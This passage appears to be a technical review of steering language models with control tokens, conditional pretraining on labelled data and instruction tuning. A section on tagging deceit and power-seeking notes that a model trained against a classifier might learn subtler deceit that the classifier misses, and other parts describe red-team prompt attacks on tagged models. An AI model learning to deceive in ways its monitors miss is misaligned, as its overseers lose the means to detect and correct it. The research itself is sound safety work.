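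They trained the joining token on pairs drawn from 11 behaviours and held back four: German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences. Each of these four had its own trained token, but the joining token was never trained with them. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement. "New" combinations include at least one held-back behaviour.

| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
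|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Tokens with the trained joining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Joining token plus written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Merged LoRA add-ons | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Activation steering | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

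Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states partway through the layers. Its near-zero scores are weak evidence about the method in general, since it isn't designed for hard requirements like an exact word range. Written instructions are the more important baseline because they need no training. They also did worse on the new combinations, so those combinations are harder in themselves. German in title case is one example, because German already capitalises all its nouns.

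The tokens' advantage over instructions depends on the model. On new combinations of three behaviours, tokens scored 5 to 7 points higher than instructions in the three Qwen models and 3 points higher in SmolLM3. They scored about the same in the two Llama models and 2 to 3 points lower in OLMo and Gemma. A Qwen model wrote the training answers, which may have helped the Qwen models. On these combinations, using tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone in every model.

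Order also matters more for tokens than for written instructions. Rearranging three tokens changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 21 to 26 points on average, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, compared with 15 to 18 points for written instructions. Tokens did worse than instructions once a fourth requirement was added, an answer in the data format JSON. Qwen3-14B scored 53.5% with tokens, 64.4% with instructions and 67.5% with both. Rearranging four tokens changed the result by 60 points.

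### What a single vector can't do

In all these experiments, the vector seems to select a behaviour that the frozen layers could already produce. With steering tokens this is true by design, because the teacher is the same model. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which tries to teach skills through new tokens, states informally that the new task must not be too different from those in pretraining, because the frozen weights have to contain the mechanisms for it.

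*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example where this limit matters. A model has learned to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *k* heads in *n* flips, its best estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so six heads in ten flips give about 0.58.

Now suppose every coin in the new task has a chance of heads of either 0.2 or 0.8. Six heads in ten flips make a 0.8 coin 16 times as likely as a 0.2 coin, so the model should predict heads on the next flip with probability 0.76. A prompt made of extra flips can't teach the model this. Extra heads would raise its prediction after six heads but also after four, where the right answer is 0.24. An equal number of extra heads and tails would pull both predictions towards 0.5.

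A trained vector doesn't have to correspond to any real flips, so it might have avoided this restriction. In the experiments, trained vectors improved the predictions but could not fully adapt the model to the two-coin task. Changing the weights gave more flexibility, because it can alter how the model updates its predictions after each flip.

Theory alone doesn't settle how tight the limit is for a large language model. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class, given the right prompt. They also prove that for a given single transformer layer, there are datasets that no prompt, however long, can make it memorise. The first result doesn't guarantee that a developer's existing model has this flexibility, because the proof allows the transformer to be chosen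 for the purpose.

The best candidate for counter-evidence is a trait that has no name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a token to produce answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Five examples in the prompt produced such answers 28% of the time, and the trained token produced them 67% of the time. So a token's vector can call up behaviour that a few examples often fail to produce.

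Part of this success may come from brevity, since 63% of the token's answers were also short. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the token does more than shorten answers, because only 4% were short when they also asked for plenty of numbers. But only 24% of those answers met the probability test, compared with 11% for the examples. Either way, Gemma's frozen layers produced the answers. The result therefore counts against a stricter claim, that a vector can do only what a prompt can, but not against the limit itself.

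A trained vector also depends on pretraining for its meaning. Radevski and colleagues found that the ordinary word closest to their French token was "French", and that the closest to their length tokens were numbers such as "50" and "70". This is partly due to the vectors' starting values. The joining token, which started at zero, wasn't close to any word, but it would still be useless without layers that can already follow two requests at once. The prompt "Give me a … answer" also relies on earlier training, because an instruction-tuned model already treats whatever fills the gap as a description of the answer, an ability that a base model has less of.

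The vector also has little use without the layers it was trained with. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), tokens trained while the model's other weights were changing had little or no specific effect in the original model.

To train a "safe" token in a frozen model, a developer would need harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts. The method could work if the layers already distinguish the two, which is likely in a model trained on a large share of the web. The model would still be just as able to write harmful text, because with the weights frozen and the token missing from the output table, its predictions for every prompt without the token are exactly the same as before.

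## Control tokens written into the pretraining data

A token trained in a frozen model can only trigger behaviour that the layers can already produce. If a developer instead adds the token to the pretraining data, training updates the layers along with the token, so the model can learn to write differently depending on which token comes first. This method, called conditional training, requires a label for each document or sentence, such as its source or a classifier's score. The developer turns each label into a token or a short string and puts it in front of the text.

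### What a label adds to the prediction

An ordinary corpus mixes many kinds of writing, so the model has to infer from the text so far which kind it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as a mixture. If *c* is the text so far, *x* the next token and *f* the kind of text, then

*P*(*x* | *c*) = Σ *P*(*x* | *c*, *f*) · *P*(*f* | *c*),

where the sum runs over every kind *f*.

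The paper's example is a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit. Suppose the next word is "honestly" with probability 0.0001 if the text is from Wikipedia and 0.01 if it is from Reddit. If the text so far fits both sources equally well, the model should give "honestly" a probability of about 0.005. A few chatty sentences might make Reddit 95% likely to be the source, which raises the probability to about 0.0095. A prompt writer can therefore steer the model towards either kind of writing.

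A model trained with source labels receives *f* as part of its input, so the factor *P*(*f* | *c*) drops out. Given the Wikipedia label, the probability of "honestly" should be 0.0001 whether or not the chatty sentences are present. In a real model, the chatty sentences may still change this probability, because the labels in its training data nearly always matched the text.

The label lowers the loss only if it says something about the coming text that the earlier text doesn't already reveal. Let *H*(*Y* | *C*) be the lowest average loss that any model could reach on the coming text *Y* after reading the context *C*, and let *H*(*Y* | *C*, *F*) be the lowest it could reach with the label *F* as well. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the coming text, given the context:

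*I*(*Y*; *F* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*, *F*).

A label with two possible values can lower the total loss on a document by at most ln 2, or 0.69, on average, however long the document is. Over 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0007 per token. Most of the reduction comes in the opening sentences, before the source is obvious from the text. After that, using the label hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to reinforce its use. Castillo and colleagues, who feed labels to the model through a separate channel, address this by giving each segment of a document its own labels. They also splice documents together so that the earlier text predicts less of what follows.

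A token does not gain control over a model's behaviour just by being common in the training data. If a developer puts the same token in front of every document, *F* never varies and the mutual information is zero. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested this with a model of 1.5 billion weights. They put the same two marker tokens, with nothing between them, before every 4,096-token sequence of a 100-billion-token training run, so each marker appeared about 24 million times. The training curve hardly changed, and the model's average score on nine tests was 46.7%, the same as without the markers.

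### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Many labels come from programs that classify text and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose 20% of the replies in a corpus are polite and the rest are rude, and a classifier puts a "polite" tag on 90% of the polite replies and 10% of the rude ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it tags 180 polite ones and 80 rude ones, so 180/260, or 69%, of the tagged replies are polite. A model that matched this data exactly would be rude in 31% of the replies it wrote after the tag, and more training on the same labels wouldn't lower that rate.

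In this example, tagging rude replies by mistake does more harm than missing polite ones. If the tag landed on every polite reply but still on 10% of the rude ones, the share of tagged replies that are polite would only rise to 71%. If it landed on 1% of the rude replies instead of 10%, the share would rise to 96%. The share also depends on how common polite replies are. With the original error rates and a corpus in which only 2% of replies are polite, it would be 16%.

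The same error rate does less harm when a developer wants to avoid something rare. Suppose 2% of sentences are abusive, and a classifier puts a "good" tag on 90% of the clean sentences and 10% of the abusive ones. Out of 1,000 sentences, it tags 882 clean ones and 2 abusive ones. Only about 0.2% of the tagged sentences are abusive, roughly a ninth of the original rate.

### CTRL

Ficler and Goldberg conditioned text generation on labels in 2017, and *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to a large transformer with 1.63 billion weights. The model trained on 140 gigabytes of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums. The developers cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a code for the source at the start of each one. Labelling took almost no work and needed no classifier, since they knew where each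 text came from.

The same opening words lead to different text under different codes. After "A knife", the "Horror" code produced a scene with a scream and a weeping spider, while "Reviews" produced a customer's praise for a sharp set of kitchen knives and a 4.0 rating. After "My neighbor is", "Relationships" produced a complaint about a jerk, while "Legal" produced a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool.

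Part of CTRL's training corpus had web addresses in front of the documents. The model learned how the parts of an address relate to the text, so a user could invent an address with a particular site, topic or date and get text to match. Keskar and colleagues could also use the model to estimate which part of the training data a passage most resembled, because by Bayes' rule the probability that a passage came from source *f* is proportional to *P*(passage | *f*) · *P*(*f*).

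Keskar and colleagues illustrated the control codes with samples but didn't count how often they worked. A code that names a source also brings in everything typical of that source. For example, "Wikipedia" changes the topic, tone and layout together, so a developer who only wants fewer insults has to accept the other changes too.

### Good and bad sentences

A source label applies equally to an insult and the harmless sentences around it, so Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled single sentences, or single lines of code, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They tried to reduce abusive text, personal information such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. To score abuse, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. For the other two, existing tools counted personal details per character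 in each sentence and style violations per character in each line of code.

Korbak and colleagues put a "good" tag before each sentence that scored well enough and a "bad" tag before the rest. For personal information and code style, a single detected problem was enough for a "bad" tag. They left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability. All their models used the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million weights, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

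They compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that use the scores:

| Method | What training does with a low-scoring sentence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Trains on it like any other |
| Conditional training | Trains on it after a "bad" tag |
| Filtering | Drops the whole document if its average score is too low |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of each token in it |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight in the loss |
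| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights it by how far its score differs from the model's own estimate |

To test conditional training, they started each sample with the "good" tag. In the two text tasks, they blocked both tags from being generated by setting their probability to zero, so the opening tag alone had to influence up to 128 tokens. In the code task, they blocked only the "bad" tag, so the model could write a new "good" tag before each line. The software later removed these added tags.

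Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, and the conditional training score was still falling when training ended. Korbak and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's predictions and those of GPT-3 as a rough measure of general ability. On each of the three tasks, none of the other four methods beat conditional training on both measures. Filtering came close and produced the cleanest code, but it reduced general ability more than conditional training did on the personal information and code tasks.

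The two weighting methods reduced unwanted text only slightly. In the toxicity runs, reward-weighted regression multiplied each sentence's loss by *e*⁻ᵖ, where *p* is the probability that the sentence is toxic. A sentence that was certainly toxic still counted 37% as much as a clean one, which may explain the weak result.

The conditional models also did about as well as ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, and at a set of language-understanding tasks after further training on each task. But they did worse than ordinary models at writing working programs, and there filtering and the two weighting methods matched or beat the conditional models.

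The programs that supplied the labels also scored the samples, so their mistakes don't show up in these results. In the politeness example, 31% of the tagged replies are rude because the classifier mistook them for polite. If the same classifier graded the model's output, it might find no rudeness. The thirteenfold drop in toxicity is likewise a drop in what Detoxify recognises as toxic.

Korbak and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts that another model, InstructGPT, wrote to provoke bad output. They did this for ten rounds, each building on the most effective prompts so far. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models. The most effective toxic prompt found against the ordinary model raised its toxicity score to 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model.

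The prompts that drew the most personal information from the conditional model were lists of invented email addresses. Its responses contained 0.058 personal details per character, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model on its worst prompt. Each model was attacked using a separate search for prompts, so the ordinary model may never have been tested on such a list. But the "good" tag evidently didn't stop the conditional model from continuing an obvious pattern, and the attacks were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

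### Adding the tags late in training

Korbak and colleagues tested whether the tags have to be there from the start by adding them to the training of ordinary models after 50% or 90% of it was complete. All the models saw the same total amount of text. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the second half and 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth. A model with late tags did as badly after one round of attacks as the fully tagged model did after ten.

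The tags added late started at a disadvantage. Their vectors began as the average of the existing ones, and the models got worse in both behaviour and general ability for about the first 100 million tokens. That is nearly a third of the shorter run but a much smaller part of the longer one, which also did worse than tagging from the start.

The comparison also doesn't show whether early tags are better than the same number of late ones, because a model that gets the tags earlier reads more tagged text. In practice, tagging earlier usually does mean tagging more text. Korbak and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is typically only 0.1% to 1.6% as large as pretraining, far less than the 10% or 50% in this experiment.

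Not every document needs a label: Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2, a far larger model than theirs, got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data. Despite its title, *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) describes fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining. The project, run by the open-data group LAION, trained existing base models of up to 20 billion weights on documents with descriptive tags in front. Its evidence for control is a toy chatbot that the tags make helpful or unhelpful.

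### Web addresses as labels

Labels can also speed up learning in general. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

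The final unlabelled stretch was essential. A model trained with an address in front of every document averaged only 50.3% when tested without one. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training, instead of saving them for the end, gave 56.4%.

Replacing each address with a random string, always the same one for the same site, also gave 56.7%. The label's spelling therefore made no difference to what the model learned from it; grouping the documents by site was enough. Readable addresses still have an advantage, because users can invent new ones for their prompts. Gao and colleagues wrote an address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, which doesn't exist. Adding these addresses to the prompts raised the labelled model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the ordinary model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. The full invented address never occurred in training, but its pieces did, in comparable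 positions, whereas a special token can't be split into pieces the model has already seen.

On a test of common-sense questions with no worked examples, the labelled model scored 54.7% without an address. A trivia site's address raised the score to 60.9%, while that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The model also generated less toxic text when it started from en.wikipedia.org than when it started without an address. The ordinary model showed a weaker version of this effect, presumably because ordinary web text often mentions web addresses.

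Fan and colleagues tested which labels help. They put a label between two marker tokens before 90% of their training text and left the space between the markers empty for the other 10%. In tests that gave five worked examples with each question, a model trained with full web addresses as labels needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without examples, the labelled model was hardly better than the ordinary one (46.9% against 46.7%). They also couldn't reproduce the gain from the schedule used by Gao and colleagues, possibly because they used different data and test software.

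Labels for educational quality, or for topic and format, didn't speed up training. This fits the information argument. A quality score from 0 to 5 has six possible values, so it can lower the total loss on a text by at most ln 6, or about 1.8. The topic and format labels have 576 combinations, which gives a limit of about 6.4. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, even the larger limit is only about 0.006 per token, too little to show up on a training curve. A web address has a higher limit because it picks out one page among millions. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality and topic labels do speed up training if they are fine-grained enough.

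A label can give control without speeding up training. At test time, Fan and colleagues gave the topic-and-format model a label that matched each test, and its average rose from 46.7% to 47.5%. They also strengthened the labels with a method called classifier-free guidance. The program runs the model with and without the label and combines the two scores for each token:

score = score without label + *γ* · (score with label − score without label)

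If a token scores 1 without the label and 2 with it, setting *γ* to 1.5 raises its score to 2.5. This pushes the text further towards the label than the label alone would, but it requires running the model twice. Topic and format labels worked well for this, and people can read and choose them more easily than web addresses.

### When the label is missing

Training a model with labels can make it perform worse when the labels are absent. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial languages, where they could control exactly what the labels reveal. Their grammar builds each sentence in five stages, each with two possible sets of rules, which gives 32 combinations. A label could reveal which set was used at none, one, three or all five stages. Half of the training sentences carried the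 label, and the other half had uninformative filler tokens in its place.

They then gave the models the beginning of a sentence without a label and checked whether the completed sentence was grammatical:

| Choices the label revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
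| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels did very badly with very short prompts. Higuchi and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the rules in use from the models' hidden states. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with detailed labels. After 50 to 100 tokens, most of the gap between these models and the unlabelled model had disappeared.

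An unlabelled model has to learn the mixture formula's *P*(*f* | *c*), the probability of each kind of text given the preceding text. A labelled model receives *f* as input, so it gets less practice at inferring it. A longer prompt makes the inference easier, and the labelled model can then use what it has learned about each kind of text. The same may be true of real text, since the web addresses in the experiment by Fan and colleagues helped only when the prompts contained worked examples.

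The problem didn't show up in the average loss. When tested without labels, models trained with labels and models trained without them had practically the same loss. When labels were supplied at test time, the loss was much lower. The problem has little effect for a developer who always supplies the control token, but one who sometimes leaves it out should check short prompts separately.

### Training the model to predict the tag

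Researchers also have to decide whether the loss should cover the tag itself. For a label *f* followed by a text *y*, the rules of probability give

log *P*(*f*, *y* | *c*) = log *P*(*f* | *c*) + log *P*(*y* | *c*, *f*).

Gao, Fan, Higuchi and their colleagues all trained only on the second term, so their models learn what follows a label but not when a label will appear. A special token used as the label can still steer the text. However, its output vector is trained no better than that of a token absent from the data, so its predicted probability doesn't indicate what kind of text the model is writing.

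Korbak and colleagues trained their models to predict both the text and the tag before each sentence, which marks it as good or bad. A developer can use the predicted tag as a warning. But a model that can predict the "bad" tag can also write it and then continue with a bad sentence, so the researchers blocked the tag during generation.

A label's position determines what the model can learn from predicting it. At the start of a document, the model can only rely on how common each label is, and Gao and colleagues found that training their models to predict web addresses there made them slightly worse. At the end, the model can use the whole text, so predicting the label amounts to classifying the document. *Beyond URLs* found that predicting labels at the end can also speed up training, with the largest gain from fine-grained topic labels. But if a label appears only at the end, no text follows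 it in the document, so the model can't learn to use it to steer what it writes next.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on text that included a tag for potentially unsafe content. They inserted the tag in every passage that their classifiers scored as unsafe, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. The 5% rate worked better than the 3% and 10% they also tried.

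With this placement, a model that predicts the tag well can also be used to detect unsafe text. If an unsafe passage has the tag at about one position in 20, the tag's probability at any point should be about 0.05 times the probability that the passage is unsafe. A value of 0.01 would then mean a 20% chance. However, an unsafe passage in training would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of running for 100 tokens without a tag, so an ideal predictor would assign untagged text a lower probability of being unsafe as the text got longer. This would favour safe continuations but make the detector less sensitive.

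Maini and colleagues use the detector in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. The program keeps several possible continuations of the prompt and extends each by one token in several ways. For each result, it calculates the probability that the tag would come next, and discards the half where this probability is highest. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining texts and repeats. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and tag probabilities of 0.03, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.002. The program discards the first and third, even though the first was the most probable text. Because it always discards half, it removes two candidates even if all four are harmless, and keeps two even if all four are harmful.

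SafeLM's training data also contained rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons. To test how well the training held up, Maini and colleagues tuned the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then trained them further on ordinary maths problems. After this, a standard model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The data changes lowered this to 20.0%, and the full method with the tag lowered it to about 8%.

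When they introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, the figure was about 30%. They conclude that the tag has to be there from the start. But the 8% matches the result for the full method, so the two models may also have differed in their pretraining data. If so, some of the gap would come from the rewritten text and refusals rather than from when the tag was introduced.

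### Tags for deceit and power-seeking

Abuse and personal information are fairly easy for a program to recognise. Dearnaley, in the 2023 forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposes extending Korbak and colleagues' method to more dangerous behaviour. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Dearnaley suggests labelling the whole pretraining corpus with tags for deceit, power-seeking, criminality and psychopathy, and for milder things such as anger. The developer would then block the unwanted tags whenever the model generates text.

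The software could block different tags for different uses. For example, it might let a novelist's assistant write angry dialogue but block the anger tag in a customer-service bot. The probability of a blocked tag would also show how close the model was to the unwanted behaviour at each token, for instance during an attack by a user. This only works if the training loss covers the tags.

Dearnaley argues that labelling old text is easier than detecting an AI's deception as it happens, because the people who wrote that text weren't trying to fool the classifier and can't adapt to it. If a developer instead trained a model to avoid a classifier's penalties, the model might learn subtler deceit that the classifier misses. When a reader asked why developers shouldn't just classify the model's output, Dearnaley replied that they should do that too, but should be careful about using the results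 for training.

The post lists several limits. A highly capable AI could invent kinds of bad behaviour that no human text contains. The developers have to name every category in advance and set a sharp cutoff for behaviour that comes in degrees. Attackers can probably find inputs that make the model misclassify behaviour. Changing a tag also means relabelling the corpus and retraining the model, so Dearnaley suggests testing tags by fine-tuning first.

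Other readers pointed out that the model would contain a switch for bad behaviour, which a software bug or a thief with a copy of the weights could turn on. The politeness example supports this worry, because only 20 of the 740 untagged replies are polite. A model that learned the labels perfectly would be rude 97% of the time without the tag, compared with 80% for a model trained on the same replies without labels. Dearnaley agrees that releasing the weights of a model with a criminality tag would be unwise, and suggests training a second model to imitate the first with that tag permanently off.

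Another objection is that a model that can't write anything bad can't warn anyone about it either. The post's answer is to tag deceitful statements but not honest reports of them. If Alice lies, her words get the tag, but the sentence "Alice lied" doesn't. The classifier has to make this distinction across billions of sentences. Deceit is probably rare in most text, so even a low rate of false alarms would mean that much of the tagged text was honest. Blocking the tag would then suppress honest text as well.

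Deceit is also harder to label than abuse, because a competent lie looks like a true statement, while an insult is visible in the sentence. A classifier that reads just the text can label only the obvious lies, and the model learns the tag from those. Blocking the tag might therefore make the model avoid clumsy lies but not convincing ones.

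## What instruction tuning and fine-tuning change

A developer who can't label a whole pretraining corpus can change a finished base model's weights with further training. Suppose three developers want the same base model to answer "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" One describes a good answer in the prompt, one adds an invented token, and one uses instruction tuning.

### One question, three methods

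A base model given only a question often doesn't answer it. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), it tends to repeat the question, add more questions, give background, or answer in a way that people find unhelpful. Similarly, someone posting on a web forum might ask about a stain and then describe the carpet.

The first developer writes "Here is a reader's question and a clear, correct reply from a professional carpet cleaner", then the question, then "Reply:". In the corpus, introductions like this usually come before advice, and "clear" and "professional" probably come before good advice more often than bad, so the prompt makes one kind of text much more likely than the others. According to Lin and colleagues, even the opening "Thank you for asking! The" can be enough for an untuned model to continue with a fluent answer.

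The second developer adds a token named "good-answer" to the vocabulary and puts it before the bare question. The token is untrained, so its effect is arbitrary, and the model may still reply with another question.

The third developer trains the base model further on questions paired with good answers. The model then answers the bare question, without a label or description in the prompt, because its new weights make an answer the most probable continuation.

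### The data and the loss

Instruction tuning lowers the average, over all its pairs of instructions and responses, of

loss = −log *P*(response | instruction),

which is the sum of the next-token losses over the response. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. The instruction's own tokens add nothing to it. The model still reads them, and errors in the response still adjust how the layers process them, but the model gets no practice at writing instructions. Not every developer leaves them out. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, cite a study by Shi and colleagues in which training on the instructions as well gave better results.

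The dataset can be small. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 50 from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The questions were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. In tests on a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind did little.

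### How chat markers get their meaning

During tuning, the software wraps each example in a chat template. The template that Hewitt and colleagues used has a marker that opens the user's turn, another that opens the assistant's turn, and an end-of-text token after the response. The assistant marker always comes just before a response, so training adjusts its input vector, and the layers that process it, to predict the start of an answer. The model is also trained to predict the end token, so it learns to give that token a high probability when the answer is complete. The software stops generating text when the model produces the end token.

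An existing token may keep associations from pretraining. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues added a new end-of-turn token instead of reusing the end-of-text token.

The markers' names hardly matter. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" in the markers with "A" and "B", the tuned model's win rate against a standard instruction-tuned model was 41.8%, compared with 43.3% for the original names.

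Both markers appear in every tuning example, like the empty markers that had almost no effect in pretraining. But a base model already continues text in many different ways before instruction tuning, and the tuning data never shows that behaviour inside the template. Training can lower the loss by tying the new behaviour to the markers, by changing the default for all text, or by some of each. All the tuning text has markers, so the loss doesn't favour any of these. A tuned model may therefore still answer questions without the template, but its training doesn't guarantee it.

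### Evidence that tuning brings out existing abilities

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it with LIMA, a model tuned on 1,000 examples. On 300 prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. These ratings measure which answers people preferred and don't separate good format from correct content, so they are weaker evidence about the model's knowledge.

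Lin and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 token by token. They had the tuned version answer 1,000 questions, then gave the base version the same text up to each point and checked how it ranked the next token. The tuned version's token was the base version's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens often reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The two versions differed most near the start of an answer.

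This comparison favours the base model, because at each position it is given the start of the tuned model's answer, which it might not have produced on its own. A small share of different tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the remaining moves to change could still be very hard.

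Their own experiments are better evidence. They trained base models on only the responses from the LIMA dataset, without the instructions, and the models still learned to follow instructions. An automated judge preferred the answers of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model trained this way to those of a normally tuned one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. It preferred the untuned model's answers 2.4% of the time.

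The base model must already have learned which answers fit which instructions. To check this, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to an instruction's real response and to a response to a different instruction. The base model gave the real response the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned model did so in 77.4%.

Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe, and the base model gives a further question a probability of 0.2, the recipe 0.001 and an unrelated poem 0.00001. If training on responses made all answer-like text, including the poem, a thousand times as likely relative to everything else, the relative weights would become 0.2, 1 and 0.01. Among these three options, the recipe would then have a probability of 83%.

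Hewitt and colleagues next tuned the model on a single narrow task. They also tried three hand-written rules with no training. The rules raised the score of the end token as the answer got longer, penalised repeated tokens, and changed the scores of 15 words by fixed amounts. Adding 4 to a token's score, for example, multiplies its probability by about 55 before the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

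| What they did to Llama 2 | Win rate against instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| Tuned it on chess games | 2.1% |
| Tuned it on recipes | 14.6% |
| Tuned it on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Tuned it on poems | 22.9% |
| Tuned it on school maths problems | 23.7% |
| Applied the three rules | 24.4% |
| Tuned it on varied responses without instructions | 43.3% |

The models tuned on poems or maths didn't answer every question with a poem or a sum. When asked how the American states got their names, the maths model gave an ordinary answer. It often ended such answers with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. It used the full maths style only for instructions that closely resembled the training problems.

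Fine-tuning a model on a narrow behaviour can bring out general instruction following without spreading that behaviour to other topics. For example, if all the examples of cautious answers concern medicine, the model may answer questions about explosives in its general style instead of cautiously.

Some developers now include instruction data in pretraining, which would make these results less surprising. Llama 2's training data isn't public, so it may include some. But OLMo's developers didn't intentionally include any, and the model gave similar results, with a win rate of 43.7% after training on responses alone.

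Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found something similar with older models. They removed the meaning from the task descriptions in the tuning data and left only the form of the expected output. The resulting models did about as well as models tuned on the full descriptions. When training data was scarce, tuned models got 43% on classification tasks, and random guessing among the valid answers got 42.6%. In that setting, tuning may have taught little beyond which answers were allowed.

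If base models already have the abilities, a prompt might be able to replace tuning. Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three carefully styled examples. They report that the prompted models matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested the same prompt on more models. The prompted base models were competitive on the first question of a conversation, but only Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched their tuned versions. All of them did much worse on the second question, possibly because the three examples didn't include a follow-up question.

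### Evidence that tuning adds abilities

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that, in the Llama and Mistral models it tested, scores in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning kept rising with the number of tuning examples, following a power law. If tuning taught only format, the gains should have levelled off after a few examples. A handful of examples fixed the style of the maths answers, but improving their accuracy took many more.

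*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the two effects by behaviour. It counts a change as superficial if adjusting only the last step, from hidden state to token scores, can reproduce it. Such changes were enough to make a base model's answers safe and non-toxic, but they left a clear gap on maths problems and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Harmlessness is therefore one of the easier behaviours to set with a control token.

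In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the two sides mean different things by "superficial". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with the model's help, where the program includes any prompt, training data or extra weights. The hypothesis is then that short programs are enough for many hard tasks.

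Some of the programs they found are very short. Without help, none of their base models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A single input vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold fifteen times as much information, so storage doesn't limit a control token in a frozen model.

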